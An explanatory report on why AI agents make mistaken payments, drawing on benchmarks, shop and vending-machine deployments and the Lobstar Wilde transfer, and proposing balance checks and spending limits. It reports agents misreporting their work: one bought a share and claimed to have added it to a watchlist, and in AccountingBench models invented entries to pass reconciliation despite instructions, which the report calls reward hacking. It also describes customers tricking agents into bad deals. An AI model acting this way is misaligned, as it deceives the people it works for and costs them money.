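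That case comes from τ²-bench, a later version of the test. On 20 November 2026, the best airline score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies that host models, and it runs the test to compare those companies rather than to find the most capable model. An agent also fails the test if it never makes a change the customer was entitled to, so an 80% score doesn't mean that 20% of payments went wrong.

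### Extra actions

Newer models do not always make fewer unwanted changes. Toloka, which runs its own model rankings, reports in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* that every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower than its GPT-5.5 counterpart on 711 business workflows. It examined workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed. Two-thirds of those failures involved either an unnecessary action, such as creating a duplicate record, or a wrong value written to a system.

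In accounts-payable software, an extra action could be a second payment. But Toloka's two-thirds figure applies only to workflows where the newer model did worse, not to all failures. The workflows are also private, so outsiders can't check the result.

*SecondChance* (2026), a test of whether agents can recover from their mistakes, includes an example of an unintended purchase. A user asked an agent running on Qwen3-32B to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it ordered one share at 100 and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The simulated trading system could cancel the order but not erase it.

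The researchers examined 30 errors from the same set of tasks to see whether the agent could still restore the correct state. In nine cases this became impossible as soon as the agent made the faulty call. In 14 it was still possible when the run ended, and the other seven were unclear. The researchers chose runs that already contained an error, so these numbers give some indication of how often an error can be undone but don't measure how often agents make one.

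### Wrong figures in financial analysis

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions about company accounts. Of 357 recorded runs from an existing dataset, 190 gave wrong answers, and the paper sorts these by the earliest cause of the error.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that was missing, wrong or did not support the answer | 145 | 76.3% |
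| Wrong definition, formula, method or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that were not comparable, for example because of different units | 8 | 4.2% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting error | 2 | 1.1% |
| Wrong or out-of-date period | 3 | 1.6% |

In one run, an agent looked up the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. In another, an agent correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported a $6 million increase.

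A single call to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned each label, and nobody checked the labels by hand. But the gap between 145 and two is so large that it would remain even if many of the labels were wrong. It also fits pashpashpash's account of the Lobstar Wilde transfer. Software that only repeated an agent's calculations would miss most errors of this kind.

None of these 190 errors was a wrong payment, because the agents only read filings and wrote answers. A reader may notice a wrong growth rate before anyone acts on it. The error would cause an unintended transfer only if an agent used the rate to set an amount or choose a recipient and the payment software accepted the request.

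The proportions don't apply to payments either. The agents were wrong in 53% of runs, but they were answering multi-part questions that required searching long financial documents. Paying an invoice usually requires finding one amount on one page, so errors in finding the evidence are likely to be rarer. But an agent that makes payments can also make errors that an agent that only reports figures can't, such as paying a bill twice or entering dollars in a field for cents.

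Guan and colleagues also built a checker that combines a language model with fixed rules. It accepted only 21 of the 190 wrong answers, while an ordinary LLM judge accepted 120. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, rejecting 65 and leaving 33 undecided. At that rate, a company that required the checker's approval for each payment would hold up more than half of its correct payments. The checker did much better on a simpler task, where it could recalculate each figure from official company filings. It rejected 94 of the 96 wrong answers and only 17 of roughly 500 correct ones.

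### Agents that ran real shops

Deployments with real customers expose agents to situations that test designers might not think of. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window.

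Claudius took payments through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time it told customers to pay an account it had made up. In this wrong-recipient error, the customers would send the money, rather than the agent. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid the invented account or how much the mistake cost.

The shop's losses came mostly from other decisions. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching their cost, sold them for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts and free items. The steepest fall in the shop's value followed a large purchase of cubes. Claudius meant to offer those prices, so under the definitions used for payments, these were bad deals rather than unintended transfers. Anthropic says better tools made the agent more reliable after this first phase, but gives no error rate for either period.

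Andon Labs, which made the Vending-Bench simulation and helped run the shop, later put agents in charge of seven real vending machines. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), the machines had more than 500 users and took in over $14,000. None of the agents, which ran on six models, made a meaningful profit.

The most expensive mistake began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1:

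1. A second customer, "Ben", asked to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000.
2. The agent understood this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a fair exchange.
3. Ben told it to do the sum again, and the agent agreed that he should get $50,000 of credit.
4. The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of his new credit.

Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000, or three and a half times what all seven machines had taken in. The agent multiplied correctly in step 3, but its mistake was accepting the deal, so this too was closer to a bad sale than to an unintended transfer.

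However, step 4 may have led the agent to misjudge its balance. In a later message to Andon Labs, it described Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection" and reported an account balance of about $1,001. If Ben paid only with store credit, no cash had arrived, but the published excerpts don't show whether he also made a real payment. The $49,000 was a promise of goods, so that money had not left an account, and the agent cancelled orders from the promotion after asking Andon Labs for guidance.

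These deployments can't show how often agents make unintended transfers, partly because Andon Labs handled refunds by hand and kept a person in charge of the final step of each purchase. That person's involvement prevented any order when someone impersonated an employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Customers at technology companies also tried to trick the agents several times a day, which is more often than people try to trick most business software. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

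### Why incident databases give a distorted picture

Public incident databases collect cases that occurred outside laboratories and company trials. The OECD's entry on Lobstar Wilde classifies the transfer as an "AI incident" because the harm had already happened. The entry is linked to news coverage, so a mistake has to attract attention before such a database can record it.

A database built from news coverage favours large and unusual losses. Someone who notices that their agent has paid a $20 bill twice will probably ask the supplier for a refund and tell nobody else, and someone who doesn't notice can't report it. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistaken payments, of which 990 are for $20 and ten are for $100,000. If journalists cover half of the large ones and none of the small ones, the database will contain five cases, all for $100,000. A reader could conclude that mistaken payments are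 rare and always large.

An incident database also doesn't record correct payments. Ten entries in a year could mean a high error rate if agents made 1,000 payments, or a very low one if they made 100 million.

A single entry can still show that a type of failure is possible, though not how often it happens. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

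### Why a low average rate can still be costly

If an agent makes an error in a fraction p of its payments, and each payment is independent of the others, then over n payments:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate | 100 payments | 1,000 payments | 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

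An agent that gets 99.9% of payments right has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 payments. Barton and colleagues' best result for token swaps was the same 99.9%. Such an agent also has a 37% chance of making no errors in 1,000 payments, which could convince its principal that it is perfectly safe.

The cost depends on the size of the errors as well as their number:

expected loss = number of payments × error rate × average loss per error

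A test that only counts correct payments would give 99.9% to any agent that gets one in 1,000 payments wrong, whatever the size of its errors. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a month and its errors are rounding mistakes of two cents, its expected loss is two cents a month. If another agent makes as many payments but sends its whole balance when it errs, its expected loss is $5,000 a month, assuming a $5,000 balance that the principal refills each time.

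Rabanser and colleagues leave rule violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since averaging could hide a rare disaster. They do score the severity of violations, but the heaviest weight is only four times the lightest, while the losses in this example differ by a factor of 250,000. GPT-5.5's violations had an average weight of 0.6, where 0.5 is medium severity and 1 is high, so at least one must have been high-severity. We can't tell from the score whether that violation involved money.

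The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful. If GPT-5.5 had the same 79.5% chance of success in every τ-bench run, about 13 of the 26 tasks should have had mixed results. Only five did, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Payment errors may cluster in the same way. An agent that uses the wrong number of decimals for one token will get every payment in that token wrong, but a principal who never uses the token will see none of these errors. An average error rate over many users would therefore not reflect what principals who use the token see, or what those who don't use it see.

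Small tests can't rule out rare errors. If an agent makes 78 independent test payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3.8%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the agent would need to make about 3,000 payments in a row without an error. The test payments would also have to resemble those it will make in real use, including payments from accounts that already hold money and payments that time out.

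## What should be checked before and after a payment?

Testing can't rule out rare errors, so the software around an agent should check every payment as it happens. The procedure below is a design based on ordinary programming practice, and its success rate is unknown.

### The procedure

The software starts with a request and a proposal. The request is what the principal asked for, or an invoice or receipt that sets the amount, and the software stores it outside the model. The proposal is the model's tool call, which gives a recipient, an asset, an amount and a reason.

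```
pay(request, proposal):
    stop if the session is new and the account rebuild is unfinished
    hold back all other payments from this account

    before = read the account now      (total and available)
    due    = calculate the amount from the request, in base units
    save request, proposal, due, before and idempotency key

    stop if the proposal differs from the request or from due
    stop if due + highest possible fee > before.available
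    stop if due > maximum share × before.total

    simulate the payment, if the payment system allows it
    stop if the simulated change differs from due + fee

    mark the payment "sent", then send it with the key
    stop if the outcome is unknown

    after = read the account again
    stop if before.total − after.total differs from due + fee
    mark the payment "settled" and release the other payments
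```

"Stop" means the software makes no more payments from the account and sends the principal the figures that disagree. Stopping doesn't bring back money that has already left, but it does prevent a repeat. A company paying 200 salaries with a faulty tool would lose one payment instead of 200.

The reason should name a record that code can look up, such as "invoice 1042" or "the tokens from purchase 17". A reason like "gift for David" helps someone reading the log later, but it gives the software no figure to compare. The maximum share is a spending cap, set at 25% of the account in the examples below.

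Fees may come out of a different balance from the payment. The network fee for sending USDC on Solana is paid in SOL, so the USDC balance should fall by exactly the amount sent, and the software has to check the SOL balance separately.

### Two payments, step by step

Suppose an account holds 150 USDC, including 20 that a client has just paid in. The principal tells the agent to pass the client's payment on to a designer, and the payment service charges 0.10 USDC. In the faulty case, the agent mistakes the account's total for the client's payment.

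| Step | Correct payment | Faulty payment |
|---|---|---|
| Balance before | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| Amount due, from the client's receipt | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Amount in the tool call | 20.00 | 150.00 |
| Does the tool call match the amount due? | Yes | No, so the software stops |
| Simulated change | −20.10 | None |
| Balance afterwards | 129.90 | 150.00 |
| Fall in the balance | 20.10, as expected | None |

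The faulty payment fails the comparison with the receipt. Without a receipt, the software would have to test the agent's own figure of 150. The available-balance test would then stop the payment only because the fee raises the total to 150.10, which is more than the account holds. The maximum-share test would stop it even without a fee, because 150 is 100% of the account.

The second balance reading catches faults that occur after the model has finished. Suppose the agent correctly proposes 20 USDC, but the transfer tool uses two decimals instead of six and sends 2,000 base units, or 0.002 USDC. The balance falls to 149.898 instead of 129.90, so the software stops and does not record the designer's bill as paid.

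### What a simulation adds

A simulation runs a transaction against a copy of the ledger's current state and shows how the balances would change, without moving any money. Many blockchain tools offer this, but senders usually can't simulate a bank transfer or card payment.

In the example with the wrong decimals, a simulation would have predicted that the balance would fall by 0.102 USDC, so the software could have stopped before paying. A simulation can also expose an unexpected fee or a transaction that would fail. It can't show whether 20 was the right amount. It helps only if the expected figure comes from a separate calculation, because using the same wrong number of decimals in both places would produce matching wrong answers. For a swap between two tokens, the simulated result is only a forecast, since the price can change before the real transaction.

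### After a restart

After any restart, the agent should make no payment until software has rebuilt its holdings and pending payments from the account itself. Reading old conversations, as pashpashpash had his agent do, is not enough. Under the restart rule, the software would do the following:

1. Block all payments.
2. List every asset in the account, including any that the agent's notes don't mention.
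3. Fetch all transactions since the last payment that the agent's record marks as settled.
4. Match them to the record, and ask the payment service about any payment that was in progress.
5. Set aside enough money to cover any payment whose outcome is still unknown.
6. Save the result with the time, give it to the model and lift the block.

Strangers had put the 52 million LOBSTAR tokens in Lobstar Wilde's wallet, so software that looked up only the assets listed in its notes could have missed them.

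Step 5 matters when a payment is still under way. Suppose the account held 150 USDC when the software submitted a payment of 20 to a designer and then crashed. After the restart, the balance is still 150. The payment may have failed, or it may go through in a minute. If the agent's next job is to keep 100 USDC and move the rest to savings, it should move only 30, ignoring fees. If it moved 50 and the designer's payment then went through, the account would be left with 80. If the designer's payment turns out to have failed, the extra 20 will still be in the account.

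The software should apply the rule to every new session without waiting for the principal to report a crash, because some agent programs start a new session every day.

Rebuilding a summary from a complete record is also safer than repeatedly editing it. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) describes memory software that stores facts about a user as a Python program. When the model rewrote the program after each conversation, it dropped earlier facts, and the system correctly answered 65.7% of 300 questions about past conversations. When the software kept every fact in a log and periodically regenerated the program from the whole log, the score rose to 78.0%. The questions were about people's lives, not wallet balances, but a wallet has the advantage that its ledger is already a complete log.

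### Why ordinary software should run the checks

Pash advises checking the balance before and after a transaction, but admits that he knew this and still had an oversight that cost money. A model may also not follow a written instruction to check every time. A check written in code between the model and the payment system runs on every payment.

Code is also better at the calculations. Li asked Gemini 3 Flash 100 questions that required counting, adding or averaging records such as purchases and bank transactions, with 20 to 500 records per question. With all the records in its context window, the model got 94% right unaided and 100% when it could run Python. The records were artificial and tidy, so real ones would probably cause more errors.

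Li also tested whether an agent would give a warning that nobody had asked for. Each of 40 scenarios spread the relevant facts over two to four conversations. Some involved conflicting financial authorisations, others medicines or travel documents. Li's system gave the right warning in all 40 when software had already run a set of rules over the stored facts, but in only 21 without those results. In 20 harder scenarios, the rules raised the number of right warnings from 9 to 17.

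One rule subtracts the date of a trip from the passport's expiry date and produces a warning if the result is less than 180 days. The model writes the rule once, and Python then runs it whenever the stored facts change, without calling a model.

In another of Li's examples, two well-meaning family members give the agent conflicting destinations for a wire transfer. A model might follow the more recent message. A rule could compare the destination accounts in all instructions for the same transfer and block the payment if they differ. The software can't determine which relative is right, so it should show both instructions to the principal.

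A faulty rule gives the same wrong result every time, as Li acknowledges. For example, if a rule compares a payment in whole tokens with a limit in base units, a limit of 50 USDC acts as a limit of 50,000,000 USDC and blocks almost nothing. Li lets the model write the rules, but for payments, a person should review them and the agent should not be able to change them.

### A bank that separates the model from the money

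*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system with this division of labour. Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers make transfers by chatting with an assistant called Ryt AI. When the paper came out, the system had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month.

A transfer goes through these steps:

1. The model extracts five fields from the customer's message or photo: the recipient's name, the bank, the account number or other identifier, the amount, and a reference.
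2. A validator checks the fields against banking rules. For example, the amount can't be zero and the bank must exist.
3. If something is missing or unclear, the assistant asks the customer. A message such as "tsfr 200 to bank acc" does not name a recipient.
4. The bank's own system checks the balance and transaction limits, and screens for money laundering.
5. The customer sees a summary and chooses to approve, decline or edit it. Larger transfers also require a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint.

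The bank's system checks the actual balance for each transfer, so the model never has to keep track of it. The assistant also handles only one transfer at a time and discards the conversation when the session ends, so an old balance cannot carry over into the next session.

These checks can't catch every wrong amount. If a customer asks to send 100 ringgit and the model extracts 1,000, the amount isn't zero and the balance may well cover it. Unless a transaction limit blocks the transfer, only the customer's review can catch the error. The reference field doesn't help either, because the model fills in "Funds Transfer" if the customer gives no reference.

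Chua and colleagues, some of whom work for the bank or its AI developer, report hallucinations (output not based on facts) in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Most occurred when the assistant answered general questions, and they say the rare ones in transfers did not affect execution. The bank tolerates a rate of up to 0.5% in transfers and bill payments. At 80,000 transactions a month, that would allow up to 400 hallucinations a month, which the later checks and the customer would have to catch. The paper's figures don't show how many wrong amounts customers corrected or missed.

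### Why a fresh balance would not have saved Lobstar Wilde

If Pash's account is right, Lobstar Wilde had a current, correct balance reading but misinterpreted it. Some of the tests in the procedure would not have stopped that transfer.

| Test | Result for the Lobstar Wilde transfer |
|---|---|
| Is the balance fresh? | Passes |
| Is the amount within the available balance? | Passes, because the agent sent what it held |
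| Does the amount match the agent's own stated intention? | Passes, because the agent meant to send 52 million tokens |
| Does the amount match the 4 SOL that the stranger requested? | Fails, because the tokens were worth roughly 780 times as much, even at the lowest published valuation |
| Is the amount within the maximum share? | Fails for any maximum below 100% |
| Does the balance fall by the amount sent? | Passes, if the agent sent its whole balance |

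The two tests that the transfer fails compare it with something other than the agent's mistaken belief. In this case there was no invoice and Pash had let the agent choose its gifts, so the software would have needed to save "a gift worth 4 SOL" before the agent bought any tokens. If the agent had entered the intended amount only after reading the balance, it could have entered 52 million.

Rebuilding the holdings after the restart would also have given the software a balance from before the purchase, so it could have worked out how many tokens the agent had bought.

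### Changes between the check and the payment

The account can still change between the first reading and the payment. Holding back other payments works only for agents that use the same software, so subscription charges and the principal's own card purchases can still go through.

Some blockchains let a program combine a condition and a transfer in one transaction. For example, the whole transaction could fail unless at least 100 USDC would remain. Where the payment system doesn't offer this, a separate account that only the agent uses avoids most unexpected changes to the balance.

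Other activity also complicates the second reading. The full comparison is:

before − after = amount + fees + other money out − other money in

Suppose the agent pays 20 USDC plus a 0.10 fee, and a customer deposits 5 USDC before the software reads the balance again. The balance falls by 15.10 instead of 20.10, so the simple test fails even though the payment was correct. The software can resolve this by fetching the list of transactions and finding the deposit. If it stops at every difference without checking for an explanation, the agent will be almost unusable on a busy account.

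Unexpected changes to the balance can also cancel out. If the agent pays the designer twice and a customer pays in 20.10 at the same time, the balance still falls by the expected 20.10. Only the transaction list shows the duplicate, so the software should match individual payments as well as balances. PyStatsV1, a set of teaching materials with a simulated business, matches records by transaction identifier where it can and otherwise by amount, date and description. Matching without an identifier is less reliable because two bills from the same supplier may look alike.

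### An agent that makes accounts agree

An agent told to fix a difference between its record and the account can hide a mistaken payment by inventing an entry. Suppose an agent starts with 150 USDC and pays a 20 USDC bill twice. Its record shows one payment and a balance of 130 USDC, but the account holds 110. The agent can add a 20 USDC "supplier fee" to its record. Because the totals then match, nobody asks the supplier to return the second payment.

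A 2025 test called AccountingBench found behaviour of this kind. Penrose Labs, a research team, gave models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month, which means recording and categorising the transactions and checking the results against outside records such as bank statements. The researchers compared the models' results with a human accountant's.

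Members of the team said in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on frontpage, that the models could query the data and write their own Python tools. The models also had the company's list of accounting categories and eight months of earlier transactions to follow. Each month began with an empty context window, but the models could look up their earlier decisions, and the ledger carried over.

According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Lee notes in *AI In Accounting* that some models could not close the books for even one month. The researchers ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy.

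The models often passed the reconciliation checks even after their books had gone wrong. They could do this by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", according to a commenter's quote from Penrose's report. One model wrote that it would "just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

The researchers had explicitly told the models not to do this. One team member said the instruction reduced the behaviour at first, but that the models eventually stopped following it. Another said the errors looked more like "reward hacking", in which a model passes a test without doing the work, than like pure hallucination.

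Errors built up despite the monthly reset, because each month started from the previous month's ledger. In one case, a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The team said that models faced with such problems tended to do nothing, or to make one pass through the data without removing duplicates.

The models date from mid-2025, and no money moved because the test was about bookkeeping. Commenters pointed out that human bookkeepers also make entries, called plugs, just to force accounts to balance.

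Accounting work is still difficult for newer models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks that included reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4% against criteria written by accounting experts. That score covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how often a model invented an entry. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

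It is safer to ask the agent to report differences without resolving them. Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* describes Claude matching transactions, flagging discrepancies and producing an annotated report. The user can also ask for correcting entries, but then there is again a risk that Claude will invent them.

Software can reduce that risk by requiring every entry to cite a transaction in the account's own record, and by rejecting an entry if another entry already cites the same transaction. In the double-payment example, the second transfer of 20 USDC is real, so the agent could still cite it and label it a "supplier fee". To prevent this, the software should also require a separate bill for each payment. If the second transfer has no bill, the 20 USDC stays in the report as "unexplained", and the software makes no further payments until the principal has looked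 at it.

### Faults to inject in testing

A developer can test the checks by deliberately causing faults in a test account. PyStatsV1 does this for reconciliation. Its simulator adds a few errors, such as a bank fee missing from the company's books, so that automatic tests can confirm the software reports them.

A developer might start with an account that holds 150 USDC and an agent that owes a designer 20 USDC, with a fee of 0.10 USDC. The payment service should accept idempotency keys.

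| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Shut the software down just after it sends the payment | The new session blocks payments, finds out what happened to this one and does not pay twice |
| Surprise deposit | Add 5 USDC between the two balance readings | The software finds the deposit in the transaction list, or stops and reports a difference of 5 |
| Changed unit | Make the balance tool return 150,000,000 instead of 150, with no label | The software rejects the unlabelled figure before paying |
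| Lost reply | Let the payment go through but delete the reply | The software checks the payment's status with the original key, and the balance ends at 129.90 |

A changed unit is especially dangerous because it can disable other checks. If the software reads a balance of 150,000,000 base units as whole tokens, a payment limit of 25% of the balance becomes 37.5 million USDC, and any payment the account can cover will pass that check.

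The surprise deposit test should also include a version that imitates the Lobstar Wilde case. The developer can tell the agent to buy 60 tokens and give them away, then add 50,000 of the same token to the wallet before the agent reads its balance. The agent should still send only 60.

Faults can also occur together, so the developer should test combinations, such as a lost reply followed by a crash. The tests should also include ordinary payments without faults, because software that blocks every payment would pass tests that check only for wrong amounts and duplicate payments.

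## How much can a spending limit prevent?

A spending limit is a cap on payments that software enforces outside the model. It blocks every payment above a set size, whatever caused it, but doesn't stop wrong payments below that size. The checks before and after a payment work only if the software has the correct amount to compare against. A spending limit doesn't need that amount, so it can block mistaken payments that those checks miss.

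### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | A mistake it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | No payment above $100 | The agent pays a $100 bill five times |
| Per period | No more than $300 a day | The agent sends $300 to the wrong person |
| Per recipient | No more than $200 a month to any one recipient | The agent pays ten strangers $200 each |
| Per asset | No more than 2 SOL a day | The agent sends all its USDC |
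| Approved recipients only | Only the designer and the web host | The agent pays the web host the designer's fee |
| Separate account | A wallet that holds only $500 | The agent loses the whole $500 |

Most principals need more than one kind of spending limit. An agent with a $900 invoice and a limit of $500 per payment may send $500 and then $400, so the principal also needs a limit on total spending per period.

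A cap per period requires a running total, which is open to the same race condition as a shared balance. If $100 of a daily allowance is left and two subagents each request $80 at once, both payments may go through. The software should deduct each amount before sending the payment, and restore it only if the payment has definitely failed. If the allowance resets at midnight, an agent can also spend one day's allowance at 11:58 p.m. and the next day's at 12:01 a.m. A rolling cap, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, prevents this.

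A separate account is the simplest limit because nobody has to calculate anything. But the agent can still lose everything the account holds, which may be more than the principal put in. Pash gave Lobstar Wilde $50,000, and strangers then added tokens worth several times as much on paper. A principal who wants the limit to stay fixed needs software that regularly moves any excess to an account the agent can't reach. The principal should also turn off automatic top-ups, since otherwise each loss triggers a refill.

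### The most an agent can lose

With a cap on each payment, the worst case is:

maximum loss = the smaller of B and c × n

With a cap on each payment, the maximum loss is the smaller of B and c × n. B is the reachable balance, which is everything the agent could send, including credit and money that arrives later. The cap per payment is c, and n is the number of payments the agent makes before someone notices and stops it. If there is also a daily cap, the loss can't exceed that cap times the number of days the agent runs before it is stopped.

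Suppose an agent can reach $5,000, makes 20 payments a day and has a cap of $100 per payment.

| Time before someone notices | Payments | c × n | Maximum loss | Maximum loss with a $300 daily cap as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $300 |
| 3 days | 60 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $900 |
| 7 days | 140 | $14,000 | $5,000 | $2,100 |
| 30 days | 600 | $60,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

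In the worst case, the cap per payment no longer protects any money after 50 payments, or two and a half days. Noticing the mistake in half the time reduces the possible loss as much as halving the cap. These estimates assume that every payment is wrong and as large as the rules allow, so a typical loss would be far smaller. They also assume that the software values each payment correctly and counts every asset.

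### What a limit misses

A spending cap blocks an overpayment only if the amount sent exceeds the cap. If the cap is $500 and an agent that owes a designer $20 sends ten times too much, the $200 payment goes through. A $500 cap blocks a tenfold overpayment only when the correct amount is above $50, and a hundredfold overpayment only when it is above $5. It does not catch underpayments.

Small repeated errors are harder to notice. The x402 protocol lets an agent pay for individual web requests, such as a database query. According to OSS Korea's *x402* (2026), a conference presentation, x402 handled 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million in 30 days, an average of about 32 cents each. If an agent paid twice for 1,000 such requests every day, it would waste about $320 daily without making a payment above a dollar. A daily cap would limit the waste, but if the cap allows for busy days,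 the duplicates may fit under it for weeks.

A spending limit can also miss approvals. On some blockchains, an account holder can approve another account to withdraw tokens later. The approval itself moves no tokens, so a limit that counts only transfers wouldn't cover it. *TIP-1011*, a proposal for the payments blockchain Tempo, restricts the recipients of both transfers and approvals.

A dollar cap depends on the token's price, which can be unreliable if the token is thinly traded. At $0.0048 per token, the lowest price implied by the published valuations of Lobstar Wilde's transfer, a $500 cap allows about 104,000 LOBSTAR. At about $0.0006, the low during the recipient's sale, it would allow about 833,000, which would be worth $4,000 if the price returned to $0.0048. The cap therefore allows the most tokens just after a crash, when the price is least informative. A developer can reduce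 this risk by using the highest price from the past day, adding a cap in tokens, or blocking any asset without a dependable price.

### Caps applied to the Lobstar Wilde transfer

pashpashpash describes no spending limit on the agent. Suppose he had set a cap of 5 SOL per payment that counted only SOL. The agent's purchase of about 4 SOL worth of tokens would have passed, as it should. The transfer that followed moved 52 million LOBSTAR and, apart from any network fee, no SOL at all, so it would have passed as well.

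A cap of $500 per payment across all assets would have blocked the transfer, provided that the software had a reasonable price for LOBSTAR.

| How the software prices LOBSTAR | Value of the transfer | Result under a $500 cap |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest published valuation | About $250,000 | Blocked |
| What the recipient got by selling | About $40,000 | Blocked |
| The agent's belief that $300 had bought all 52 million tokens | About $300 | Allowed |
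| No price found, so the software counts zero | $0 | Allowed |

Uncertainty about the market price hardly matters here, because the transfer would have been under the cap only if one token had cost less than about $0.0000095, roughly 1/500 of the lowest published price. The danger is that the software uses a price that comes from the agent's own mistake, or treats a missing price as zero.

The cap would have allowed the intended gift of about $300. A *daily* $500 cap across all assets might have blocked it, because the software could have counted both the $300 token purchase and the $300 gift as spending, for a total of $600. Counting only value that leaves the wallet avoids this, but the software then needs a separate rule for trades at bad prices.

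Even with a $500 cap per payment, an agent that still treated all 52 million tokens as ones it had bought could have sent them all in instalments. At the lowest valuation, that would have taken about 500 payments, so a limit on the number of payments per recipient would also have helped.

A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer, since the beggar was a stranger. It would also have stopped every other gift to a stranger, and the agent used its LOBSTAR mostly for such gifts.

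### What tight limits cost

Suppose an agent pays 100 correct bills a month: 90 below $50, nine between $60 and $200, and one for $900.

| Cap per payment | Correct payments blocked | Most that one wrong payment can cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | $50 |
| $200 | 1 | $200 |
| $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |

Raising the cap from $200 to $1,000 to let one bill through makes the worst single mistake five times as expensive. A principal can instead keep the $200 cap and add an exception for that supplier, or require a person's approval for payments above $200.

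A blocked payment can cause worse problems than a delay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. If a booking fee brings the total to $1,010, the agent must stop, and the tickets may sell out before the user replies. A budget can also run out halfway through a task, after the agent has paid for a hotel but not for the flight.

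A spending limit also has a practical minimum. Stripe's *Machine payments* sets the smallest card payment at $0.50 when an agent pays with one of Stripe's shared payment tokens, so a lower limit would block all such payments. Stablecoin payments can be as small as 0.01 USDC.

According to ITC.ua, Pash advised developers who want agents that don't seem soulless to leave out guardrails and not to tell an agent what it can't do. In his post-mortem, he gives a similar reason, that "harmless is boring," for ending his own agent's early restrictions.

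This may well be right as advice about the text a model reads. A long list of prohibitions could make an agent dull, and Lobstar Wilde attracted thousands of followers partly because it behaved unpredictably. But a spending limit can be enforced by the payment software without appearing in the model's instructions. Under a $500 cap, Lobstar Wilde could have kept mocking beggars and giving them $300. The cap would have prevented the accident that made it famous, so a principal who wants that kind of publicity has a reason to refuse one.

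*The $450,000 lesson no one asked for*, a blog post by the company Edge & Node, takes the opposite view from Pash. It argues that an agent with a live wallet and no hard limit on transaction size is likely to cause an accident eventually, whether or not this transfer was a marketing stunt. The argument is stronger for agents that pay bills, because few of their owners would give up reliability for entertainment.

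### How current systems express and enforce limits

| System | Limits it can express | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Amount, total budget, frequency, payees, payment methods and dates | The company that supplies the payment credential and, where involved, the payment network |
| OpenAI–Stripe checkout protocol | One payment up to a maximum, to one merchant, before an expiry date | The payment provider |
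| x402 | A price or maximum for each request | A payment service checks each request, but the protocol has no overall budget |
| Machine Payments Protocol on Tempo | Price per charge, deposit per seller, spending per token and period, recipients and expiry | The developer's software and the Tempo blockchain |
| Virtual cards | Amount, merchant and expiry | The card issuer |
| Agent wallets | Varies, often per payment and per day | The wallet provider or its software |

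Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It centres on a "mandate", a signed record of what the user has authorised. If the user will be absent, they sign a list of conditions in advance. The agent later signs a particular purchase and presents both documents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the company that supplies the payment credential to compare the two in deterministic code, even if that company uses a language model for other work. The screen where the user signs must not rely on a language model either.

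One of the conditions is a total budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires that the new amount plus all earlier amounts not exceed the maximum, so somebody has to keep a running total. Farigate, which makes software for checking these mandates, records budget and frequency conditions as evidence but still lists their enforcement on its roadmap. A payment could therefore pass Farigate's current checks and still exceed the budget.

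The same specification is inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. In another example on the same page, the maximum is 20000 and the purchase is 19900, which are clearly cents. If a developer enters 20000 to mean $200 and the checking software treats it as dollars, the cap becomes $20,000. For the budget condition, the specification doesn't define whether the figure is in dollars or cents.

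AP2 was still at an early stage in mid-2026. As of 28 July, Lumar, which tracks such protocols, had found only pilots and no verified deployment by an independent company. Google had already donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online authentication.

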